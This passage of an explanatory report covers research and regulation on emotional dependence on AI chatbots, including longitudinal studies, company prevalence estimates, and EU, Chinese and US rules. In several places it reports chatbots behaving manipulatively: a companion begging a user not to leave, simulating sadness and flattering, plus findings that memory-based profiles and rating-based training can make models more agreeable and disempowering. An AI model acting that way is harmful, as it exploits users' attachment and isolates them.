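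*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up four weeks after the study, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. This suggests that a habit should not be treated as proof of dependence. It does not show that companions are harmless, since these participants had not sought one out and may have had little interest in it.

### A year of use

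Two large observational studies have followed people for about 12 months. The researchers recorded how participants used chatbots but did not assign participants to any condition.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all of them. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents said they had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

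People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next, and people whose social use increased tended to feel more isolated four months later. The researchers measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence that isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other therefore depends on the measure used.

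Repeated surveys are better evidence than a single survey because they show which change came first. Folk and Dunn also asked about events such as breakups and house moves, which could affect both loneliness and chatbot use, but they could not account for every such factor. They describe their analyses as exploratory. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

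Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 US adults who used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being. But people who used them intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and intensive use at that point was associated with lower well-being.

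The researchers suggest that chatbots displace time with other people. They multiply two estimates, the link between intensive use and time spent with others in person ($d$) and the link between that time and well-being ($b$):

$$d \times b \approx -0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

All the quantities are in standard deviations. If the explanation is right, someone whose use is one standard deviation more intensive would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower because they see people less. That is a very small difference, equivalent to about a third of a point on an IQ test, where a standard deviation is 15 points.

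The order of events is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with others only in the second survey, when they also measured later chatbot use and well-being. People might have seen less of their friends because they were talking to chatbots, or turned to chatbots because their friends had moved away. These data cannot show which happened, and the same question arises in Ana's case.

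The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the platform where the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively than those who dropped out. The researchers applied a statistical correction but acknowledge that it cannot remove every bias.

Self-disclosure, or sharing personal thoughts and experiences, is relevant to an assistant with memory because it fills that memory. People who disclosed more to chatbots at follow-up also reported slightly lower well-being, through the same link with time spent in person. Confiding in other people usually has the opposite effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports one possible explanation from Zhang and Zhao, that a chatbot cannot confide in return. It is just as possible that unhappy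 people have more to confide.

| Study | Length | What the researchers assigned | Did they vary memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and type of conversation | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | The chatbot's manner, topic and memory | Yes |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Companion or word games | No |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | Nothing | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | Nothing | No |

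Very little is known about effects beyond a few months. The year-long studies show that social use of chatbots tends to persist and is associated with slightly more isolation or lower well-being on some measures. They do not show that chatbots cause either, and they do not distinguish assistants with memory from those without it. The only trial in the table that varied memory ended after four weeks. Even if average effects are small, a few people may be seriously harmed, and a study of several hundred users could easily miss this.

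### How many people are affected

Many people now use AI in ways that could lead to attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' sample of UK adults, 33% had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Far more had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT for this than a purpose-built companion. *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) reports that such use is growing. In a nationally representative survey of US teenagers by Robb and Mann (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, roughly three-quarters had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month.

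These figures measure use, not dependence. Companies could estimate dependence more accurately because they hold the conversations, and some have published estimates from their own records.

Phang and colleagues ran classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations, so that no employee had to read them. Each classifier was a language model that answered a question about a conversation, such as whether the user seemed to depend on ChatGPT for emotional support. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", who had been among that mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Signs of emotional involvement were more common among the power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs.

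The researchers also received 4,076 responses to a survey. Power users were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The sample was far from ideal because people chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, while the voice mode was at first available only on phones.

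In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of all users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These signs included an exclusive attachment at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to dependence as defined here. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

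The signs are so rare that a small error rate could greatly inflate that number. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users without these signs, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms a week, or two-thirds of the total. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures considerably. The weekly rate also doesn't show whether the same 1.2 million people have these signs every week or different people do, in which case many more would be affected over a year.

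In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader problem, "disempowerment", in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They use the term for exchanges that could leave someone with distorted beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the rate was higher when the subject was personal, such as relationships. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for disempowerment, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse.

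Anthropic's figure measures conversations, while OpenAI's 0.15% measures people in a week, so comparing them can't show which product is safer. Each company also chose its own definitions, built its own classifier and decided what to publish. The type of product changes the result too, as in an earlier check by Phang and colleagues, where most of the classifiers detected emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

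A classifier can also detect only what people write. Ana has never told her assistant that she needs it or prefers it to her friends, so a classifier probably wouldn't flag any of her evening conversations.

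## New rules aimed at emotional dependence

Lawmakers have begun to regulate emotional dependence on chatbots before researchers have agreed how to measure it. Older safety rules mostly cover what a chatbot says, such as sexual content or encouragement of self-harm. Newer ones also cover how it behaves towards a user over many conversations, including whether it claims to have feelings, pleads with the user to stay or brings up things they confided earlier. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) calls the newer rules "relational" measures and contrasts them with "locks and blocks", which restrict access or filter output, and with accountability measures such as risk assessments.

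Australia, California and New York introduced enforceable rules between August and November 2025, after several deaths. Some of the people who died had used companion chatbots, but Adam Raine died after long conversations with ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Fraser and colleagues point out that these cases do not establish that chatbots generally cause such outcomes, though they suggest how serious harm could happen. In May 2026, the EU still had no legal framework specifically for AI companions, according to Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service.

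### The proposed EU KIDS Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026 as COM(2026) 681, would change that for minors. Most of the publicity concerned its age limits for social media, but Article 14 deals with AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. It would therefore cover most consumer assistants as well as products like Replika. As Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes it, providers would have to:

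- avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
- by default, not use information from a minor's earlier conversations, or analysis of them, in later ones, except where safety requires it;
- assess the risks before release;
- keep monitoring them afterwards.

The restriction on earlier conversations would apply to both saved entries and inferred profiles, because it covers analysis as well as information. But it limits only the use of those conversations, so a company might still store them. The phrase "by default" suggests that someone could turn memory back on, and the rule would protect a 16-year-old much less if that took only one tap in the settings.

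Micro and small enterprises would be exempt from monitoring after release, though not from the other duties. This spares them a real cost, but a company with 20 employees can run a companion app whose users are very attached to it. If the app runs on the company's own small model, the EU's Code of Practice would not require the company to monitor users' dependence either.

According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), the protections would apply unless the provider had established that a user was over 18. Chatbot companies would need some form of "age assurance", which Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* describes as including estimates based on payment card details or analysis of behaviour. A company that chose behavioural analysis would also have to infer its users' ages to decide whether it may remember them.

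Children under 13 could use chatbots only if their parents enabled and controlled access. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, doubts that this is enough. In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but only 26% of parents of children that age thought theirs did. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with AI.

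The same survey gives some support for covering general-purpose assistants. Of the young people who used AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI. That difference is too small to justify leaving assistants out. Galissaire notes that spending more time than intended is not a diagnosis of addiction.

The authorities that enforce the AI Act would also supervise chatbots under the KIDS Act. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that very large online platforms would face stricter rules. They would submit compliance plans and have an independent auditor examine new products, investigations would end within 90 days, and fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue. Chatbots outside these platforms might not be audited. If a chatbot is audited, the report would go to the Commission, and teenagers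 and parents would not necessarily see it.

The KIDS Act is still a proposal. Parliament and the Council can both change Article 14, and they must agree on a text before it becomes law. Members of Parliament may want stricter limits. The European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* describes a text from before the proposal in which they called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, objects to the proposal. It told Reuters that the proposal duplicates existing law and that collecting age data on this scale would attract criminals.

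### Memory as a cause of attachment and as a safeguard

According to Roeingh, the Commission gives two reasons for restricting memory. First, a chatbot with persistent memory accumulates sensitive information over time and can reinforce harmful patterns in the conversations. Second, memory can make a chatbot seem like someone who knows the child, for instance if it asks about an argument the child had the day before.

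But forgetting can be dangerous. Suppose that Lea, a 15-year-old, tells her chatbot on Monday night that she has been thinking about suicide. On Tuesday she asks it to help her write a note giving her guitar to a friend. Someone who knew about Monday's conversation would be alarmed, because giving away treasured possessions can be a warning sign. A chatbot that starts afresh each day would treat this as an ordinary request and might suggest a cheerful opening line.

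The safety exception in Article 14 would deal with this by letting the chatbot use Monday's disclosure on Tuesday. The exception is clearly needed, but it also creates problems.

A company can't know in advance which conversations will matter for safety, so its software has to examine all of them, and some mistakes are unavoidable. If 10,000 teenagers used a chatbot and 15 of them mentioned suicidal thoughts in a given week, a classifier that caught 14 of the 15 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would create about 114 safety notes. About 100 of those notes would concern teenagers who hadn't mentioned suicidal thoughts, and the classifier would still miss one who had. A classifier that required stronger evidence would create fewer false notes but miss more teenagers at risk.

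The exception's scope is also uncertain. Suicidal thoughts obviously qualify, but a company might argue that its chatbot should also remember mentions of loneliness, bullying or skipped meals, since each can precede something worse. Including all of these would undo much of the rule, because the chatbot would remember the subjects most likely to create a bond. An exception limited to explicit threats would leave out the vaguer remarks that often come first.

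One solution is to separate safety information from ordinary memory. The company could store a short, dated note that Lea may be at risk, let it expire after a set time, and use it only to make the chatbot more careful and direct her to help. The chatbot would not mention her argument with her mother or say that it had been worrying about her. This would preserve most of the safety benefit, but the company would still hold a sensitive note about Lea. She should be able to correct it.

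Another option is to involve a person on Monday. A new California law, described below, requires a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm to either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. If a parent or counsellor knows, less depends on what the chatbot remembers. But many disclosures are not imminent threats, and some children have good reasons for not wanting their parents to know.

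The evidence that forgetting limits attachment is also weaker than Article 14's memory rule implies. In the month-long trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, the chatbot's manner affected attachment far more than its memory did. That result comes from adults and may not hold for a 13-year-old after a year, but it suggests that Article 14's rule on simulated relationships would reduce dependence more than its memory rule would. Better reasons for the memory rule are privacy and the experiments showing that stored profiles can make some models more agreeable.

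American lawmakers have considered other ways of limiting memory. *AI Chatbot Companions*, from the Center for Industry Self-Regulation, describes a federal bill that would let parents control how long a chatbot keeps their child's data. A California State Assembly analysis of a companion chatbot bill defines an "ephemeral mode" that permanently deletes conversations from the company's systems within 48 hours. Deletion protects privacy better than a limit on use, but deleting conversations within two days would erase Lea's disclosure by the end of the week, even if she was still at risk.

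### China's draft rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, addressed dependence more directly in its December 2025 draft measures on human-like AI services. The draft covered services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with the public, and it protected adults as well as minors. It barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction or inducing dependence.

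They also had to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. The chatbot had to tell users that it was an AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If someone explicitly mentioned suicide, a human had to take over the conversation. Minors needed a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. Services with at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users had to carry out a security assessment and submit it to the authorities.

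Critics like Brcic find that the NIST framework and the AI Act lack a duty to measure dependence. The Chinese draft includes such a duty, but it comes with constant inspection of private conversations and reports to a government that also controls political speech. A provider that scored Ana's dependence every evening would learn even more about her than her 40 saved entries reveal, and the draft did not give her a right to see the score. Other countries could require measurement without copying the Chinese approach, for example by studying volunteers or publishing only totals.

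### New York and California

New York's first AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours in a long one. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The law has no special rules for minors.

A second law, S9051B, bars companies from offering minors twelve categories of "unsafe" features. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Some of the categories concern content, such as material promoting suicide. Others concern the chatbot's relationship with the child, including simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and the use of something the child confided earlier (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots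 to Stop Pretending to Care*).

The sponsor's memo mentions chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave them, as Jonas's companion does when it begs him to stay. If Jonas were 14 and lived in New York, the attorney general could act on the begging alone. Under the AI Act's ban on exploiting children, an authority would also have to show distorted behaviour and significant harm. The New York law is therefore much easier to enforce, but it is also less precise, because a chatbot that calls a child's poem wonderful might breach it without doing any harm.

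The law covers general-purpose assistants as well as products sold as companions. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition broad enough to cover almost any chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". A chatbot for customer service or research is exempt only if it cannot discuss other subjects. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

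California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires AI disclosures and procedures for suicidal users. According to the ABA Journal, individuals can sue developers that fail to comply, so an injured user does not have to wait for a regulator. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will give some information about acute crises but will not show whether users are slowly losing friends.

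PYMNTS's *California Advances Bill Regulating AI Companions Amid Concerns Over Mental Health Issues* describes an earlier version of SB 243 that would have banned reward systems that encourage compulsive use and required regular independent audits with public results. Lawmakers removed both provisions before the bill passed, but California has since brought audits back for chatbots that children use.

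California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It replaces SB 243's provisions for minors with a longer list of duties, most of which start on 1 July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risk of certain harms to children, including severe psychological harm. It must also publish a child safety policy and turn off persistent memory and push notifications by default. A company that identifies and excludes minors avoids nearly all of these duties.

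Like SB 243, Adam's Law defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, so it probably covers some general-purpose assistants. One criterion is whether the chatbot can sustain a relationship across several conversations, which Eichen and Leong take to require an ability to recall past interactions. A company could therefore argue that the law doesn't cover an assistant with no memory, which gives it a legal reason to remove memory entirely.

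| Rules | Who is protected | What users must be told | Must the company measure dependence? | Who sees the results | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Minors, and anyone the provider has not established is over 18 | The AI Act already requires an AI notice | It must assess and monitor the risk, with no settled measure | Mainly regulators, and auditors for very large platforms | AI Act authorities |
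| China (2025 draft) | All users, with extra rules for minors | That it is an AI, plus a reminder after two hours | Yes | The provider; regulators receive security assessments of large services | Regulators |
| New York (2025 law) | All users | That it is not human, repeated every three hours | No | No results to see | Attorney general |
| New York (2026 law) | Minors, and users of unknown age | The main duty is to avoid listed features | No, because the law bans features directly | No results to see | Attorney general |
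| California (SB 243 and Adam's Law) | All users, with more for children | That it is an AI; how the company protects children | Not as such, but it must assess severe psychological harm to children | Independent auditors; the public sees the safety policy | Individuals can sue under SB 243 |

### Other American states

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the state laws passed by 1 September 2026. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to refer suicidal users to help. Ten had extra protections for minors at that point, and New York has since become the eleventh. These protections usually require companies to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content, manipulative rewards for using the product, and emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking an adult for help.

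An unusually strict rule in Connecticut forbids a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Since a language model can be led into saying almost anything, a company might find it hard to show that its chatbot is incapable of them. Oregon requires companies to use clinical best practice to decide how a chatbot responds to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after being referred to help.

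Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, which is feasible because established clinical questionnaires exist. Clinicians have no agreed diagnosis of chatbot dependence, which may be one reason most states regulate its suspected causes instead.

### The dispute over "likely to create emotional dependencies"

Article 14 of the KIDS Act also targets a suspected cause of dependence, but it defines that cause by its likely effect. A company designing a chatbot for teenagers would therefore have to predict whether the chatbot's features will make them dependent. Critics doubt that anyone can predict this reliably.

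Dependence is hard to separate from attachment, especially since, as Roeingh points out, the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. It is also unclear what counts as simulating a relationship. A chatbot that never calls itself a friend can still feel like one if it is consistently warm and agreeable. This manner may come from the model's training, which Article 14 does not expressly address.

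Testing is harder still, because dependence takes months to develop and the assessment has to happen before release. A company could run a long trial, but assigning children to a chatbot to find out whether it makes them dependent would be hard to justify ethically. Trials on adults avoid this problem, but their results may not apply to children. A company would often have to base its assessment on short tests and other people's research.

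In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Ambrose (2026) favours parental controls and targeted safeguards against documented harms. On this view, a vague rule would mainly make companies cautious. They might remove all warmth from their chatbots or shut minors out, and a lonely teenager who benefits from a chatbot would lose it. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said that the Act reverses the burden of proof. This strengthens the objection, because a company unsure how to prove its product safe has more reason to withdraw it.

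Defenders can reply that the law often requires companies to foresee harm. A toy manufacturer, for example, has to consider whether a part is likely to choke a child. Article 14 similarly applies to a chatbot's design and does not require a diagnosis of any particular child. Some designs are easy to judge. A chatbot that tells a child it will be miserable when they log off, or that no human will ever understand them as well, serves no purpose that would excuse the risk.

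In the UK trial, attachment was greatest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking. A company could measure its product's level before release and, if that level is known to increase attachment in adults, would have to explain why it chose it. This evidence would not prove that teenagers will become dependent, but a standard of "likely" does not require proof.

The defenders have the better case when manipulation is obvious, but the critics have the better case when a chatbot is merely warm, attentive and always available. Lawmakers could narrow the disagreement by adding examples. The KIDS Act already does this for social media in Article 9, which bans designs "likely to encourage" compulsive use and names several, including autoplay and endless feeds. A similar list for chatbots could include pleading with users not to leave, claiming to be irreplaceable and discouraging contact with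 friends. Companies would know what to avoid, and the general wording would still cover new techniques. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports the proposed Act but asks for protections that are clearly defined and independently verified. Independent verification matters because companies have an interest in finding that their own products are unlikely to cause dependence.

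### Adults and the Digital Fairness Act

Little of this protects Ana. Once her provider established that she was over 18, Article 14 would no longer restrict what her assistant remembers about her or how it behaves towards her. California and New York would entitle her to be told that her assistant is an AI and to receive a referral if she expressed suicidal thoughts, but she already knows the first and has not expressed such thoughts. Among the rules compared here, only China's draft would have required anyone to assess whether an adult like her was becoming dependent.

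An adult might get the protections meant for children by leaving their age unverified. Brinsa points out that in New York, users get the child's version until the company has established that they are adults. If Ana did this, her assistant could not use what she had confided earlier. She would have to choose between the full product and the safer one, and could not get a mix of the two, such as an assistant that remembers her diet but does not act hurt when she leaves.

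There are good reasons to treat adults differently. They are entitled to choose comforting products that others consider bad for them, and many want an assistant to remember them. Marta, the widow with the companion chatbot, would lose something she values if a law made it forget her husband's name. But freedom of choice is a weaker argument against assessing a product's effects than against restricting it, because people can choose better if they know what prolonged use does.

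The usual division between companions and assistants does not justify leaving out assistants either. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating AI companions from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint". It attributes the risks to the technology and design features that both share. Ana's assistant began as a tool for work emails, and its role changed without any change in the product.

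The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law on manipulative and addictive design, is the best prospect of new protection for adults. Goutbeek (2026), a fellow at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues that existing EU rules on AI companions are insufficient and makes three proposals for the new law. BEUC similarly finds that the AI Act, the GDPR and consumer law offer limited practical help against designs that cause dependence. Consumer law suits rules against such designs because it protects adults and applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

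The Commission has taken longer over this law than over the KIDS Act. Reuters' *EU targets social media ‘addictive design’ with new child protection rules* (2026) reported in May that the EU planned tighter regulation under it, and in late September Galissaire still described it as forthcoming. Telos' *Protecting children’s minds* expected the Commission to present a draft in December 2026 and Parliament to work on it throughout 2027. Companies would then probably get time to prepare, so even on that schedule Ana could use her assistant for several hundred more evenings before any new duty applied to it.

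## How long-term effects could be monitored

Although new protection for adults is some way off, EU law already requires some companies to monitor their products after release. These duties cover few AI assistants, and the one that comes closest to requiring companies to measure psychological effects will not apply to ChatGPT until January 2027.

### Monitoring duties in EU law

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for such systems. The provider must also write a monitoring plan, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for it.

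The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include managing risks to health, so a monitoring plan could cover psychological harm. But most assistants and companions are not classed as high-risk, so the Act does not require their providers to have a plan.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. Providers must report once they have established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, they must normally do so within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread breach of the law or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The article formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules that make a system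 high-risk, which creates the same doubt as with Article 86.

Draft guidance by the European Commission (2025) defines serious incidents to include "serious harm to a person's health". The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft counts serious psychological conditions as such harm. One purpose of reporting incidents is to detect risks early, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Early detection is realistic when a hiring tool wrongly rejects 400 applicants in one day. A gradual loss of friends is harder to report as an incident because it has no obvious date, which is equally a problem under the Code of Practice.

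Article 55(1)(c) requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by a group of law firms, the Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance gives companies one less reason to avoid reporting incidents.

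### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, goes further by requiring online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, including negative effects on users' physical and mental well-being. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (Commission announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). Breaches can cost OpenAI up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

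It is not clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the designation leaves the chatbot's conversations largely uncovered. A request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a discussion about whom to vote for may not. On this reading, OpenAI would have to consider the effects of Ana's restaurant searches but not those of her evening conversations about her day.

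There is also a case for a wider reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that a company must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and that the chat function is arguably one of these. The way ChatGPT works supports this reading. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, explains that users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT automatically determines when to consult the web. Searches and other replies can alternate within one conversation, and assessing the mental effects of only some of them would be artificial. But this is a practical argument about a legal question, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

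OpenAI will also have to undergo an annual independent audit, although Olaizola Rosenblat notes that companies select their own auditors. Vetted researchers will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, already uses this right to examine whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Vetted researchers could ask OpenAI how many hours people spend on ChatGPT with memory on and off. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which would not include private conversations.

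One DSA rule might apply to memory itself. It requires very large services that use recommender systems to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that ChatGPT's use of memory to shape answers should count as profiling, but also that the existing switch for turning memory off could satisfy the rule. If so, the rule would give Ana no option she does not already have.

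Kommerskollegium doubts that the DSA's duties on systemic risk will do much about slow effects, because the law sets no threshold for when authorities must act on influence that is lawful but cumulative. The Commission nevertheless opened DSA proceedings in April 2024 over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for using it and whose design the Commission considered potentially addictive. The duties also depend on size. A companion app with two million devoted users falls far below the user threshold, and it may be neither a search engine nor a platform. The Commission has indicated, according to the news agency Agence Europe, that an assistant built into a larger designated service may be covered through that service.

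### Reports of harm

Medicines are a useful comparison because companies must assess their risks before sale and monitor their safety afterwards. Kommerskollegium argues that such duties have steered innovation in pharmaceuticals without preventing it, and sees no principled reason to exempt AI systems with foreseeable effects on a whole population. The comparison is imperfect because every packet of a drug contains the same substance in a known dose, while two users of an assistant never have the same conversations. Still, drug safety shows why one method is not enough, since reports from doctors and patients can raise a suspicion but researchers need studies of many patients to test it.

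Reports work best for harm that is sudden, severe and unusual. If a drug causes a liver disease that almost nobody otherwise gets, a few dozen reports may be enough to reveal it. Loneliness is harder to detect this way because so many people experience it anyway. Suppose that 5% of adults lose touch with a close friend each year. Among a million users of an assistant, 50,000 would do so even if the assistant had no effect. If the assistant caused another 2,000 cases, few of the 52,000 people would report anything, and none could tell whether they were among the 2,000.

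The number of reports also depends on publicity. After a widely publicised lawsuit, complaints might triple in a month even if the product had not changed.

### Provider logs

A provider's logs show how long each person talks to an assistant, at what hours, and what they write. The provider already has these logs, and they cover every user. It could use them to study a new memory feature by releasing it in some countries before others. If average evening use rose from 30 to 36 minutes where people had the feature, and from 30 to 33 where they did not, the feature probably added about three minutes. The UK's month-long trial could not measure this because its schedule was fixed. The comparison would not show whether the extra three minutes harmed anyone.

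To look for dependence, the company would need a detector that reads the conversations or analyses patterns of use. Suppose that 1% of a million users are dependent. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it flags 90% of dependent users, and a specificity of 95%, which means that it correctly passes 95% of the others. It would flag

$$10{,}000 \times 0.90 = 9{,}000$$

dependent users, and

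$$990{,}000 \times 0.05 = 49{,}500$$

users who are not dependent. Only about 15% of the people it flagged would be dependent, and it would miss 1,000 who were.

A detector this unreliable about individuals can still be useful for estimating a total. If $f$ is the share of users it flags, the true share $p$ is

$$p = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.0585 - 0.05}{0.85} = 0.01$$

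The correction gives the right answer only if the company knows the error rates very precisely. If the specificity were 94.5%, the detector would flag 63,450 people, and a company that assumed 95% would estimate that 1.6% of users were dependent, when the true figure was 1%. To learn the error rates, researchers would have to interview a sample of flagged and unflagged users and decide independently who was dependent.

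Trends are hard to detect for the same reason. If dependence rose by half, from 1% to 1.5%, the number of flagged users would rise by only about 7%. A change in how people write or in users' ages could easily produce a rise of that size.

### A panel of users

Researchers could recruit several thousand adults, including some who do not use assistants, and survey the same people every three months for several years. They could ask about things that usage logs cannot show, such as how often people phone their friends, how they sleep, and whether they have tried and failed to use the assistant less.

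Economides and colleagues propose something close to this. Language models would judge an assistant's replies before release, and experts would rate them during use. After release, researchers would use questionnaires adapted from clinical and educational testing to track changes in users' confidence, the quality of their decisions and their ability to think independently. The proposal covers outcomes that studies of loneliness leave out, but it does not include a finished test. Several of its authors also have roles in businesses that work on AI or behaviour. To test for lost skills, researchers could also ask participants to write a difficult email without help once a year and have someone grade it blind.

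Like the year-long surveys, a panel would show the order of events. If Ana's calls to her friends fell in April and her evening conversations grew longer only in June, the longer conversations did not start the decline. If the conversations grew longer first, they might have started it, though something the researchers never asked about could also explain both changes. A quarterly question about friends might also remind Ana to phone them, which would change the behaviour the survey is measuring.

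### A trial of memory

To find out whether memory causes a change, researchers would have to assign it at random. They could recruit adults who have just signed up for an assistant, turn memory on for half of them and off for the rest, and let everyone use the assistant as much as they liked for a year. Random assignment would make the groups similar at the start in loneliness, jobs and other respects. Participants would notice which version they had, as they did in the UK trial, so their expectations could affect their answers.

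The trial would need to be large. Suppose that memory changes loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people per group is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2(2.80)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If 40% of participants drop out, researchers must recruit about $1{,}570 / 0.6 \approx 2{,}620$ per group, or 5,240 in all. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect to 0.05 would quadruple these numbers.

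Some people would not keep to their assigned group. If 20% of those without memory switched to another assistant that had it, the average difference between the groups would shrink to about 0.08. The trial would then need to start with about 4,090 people per group for about 2,450 to finish. Asking everyone about loneliness at the start and adjusting for their answers would cut the required number roughly in half, if people's first and last answers had a correlation of 0.7.

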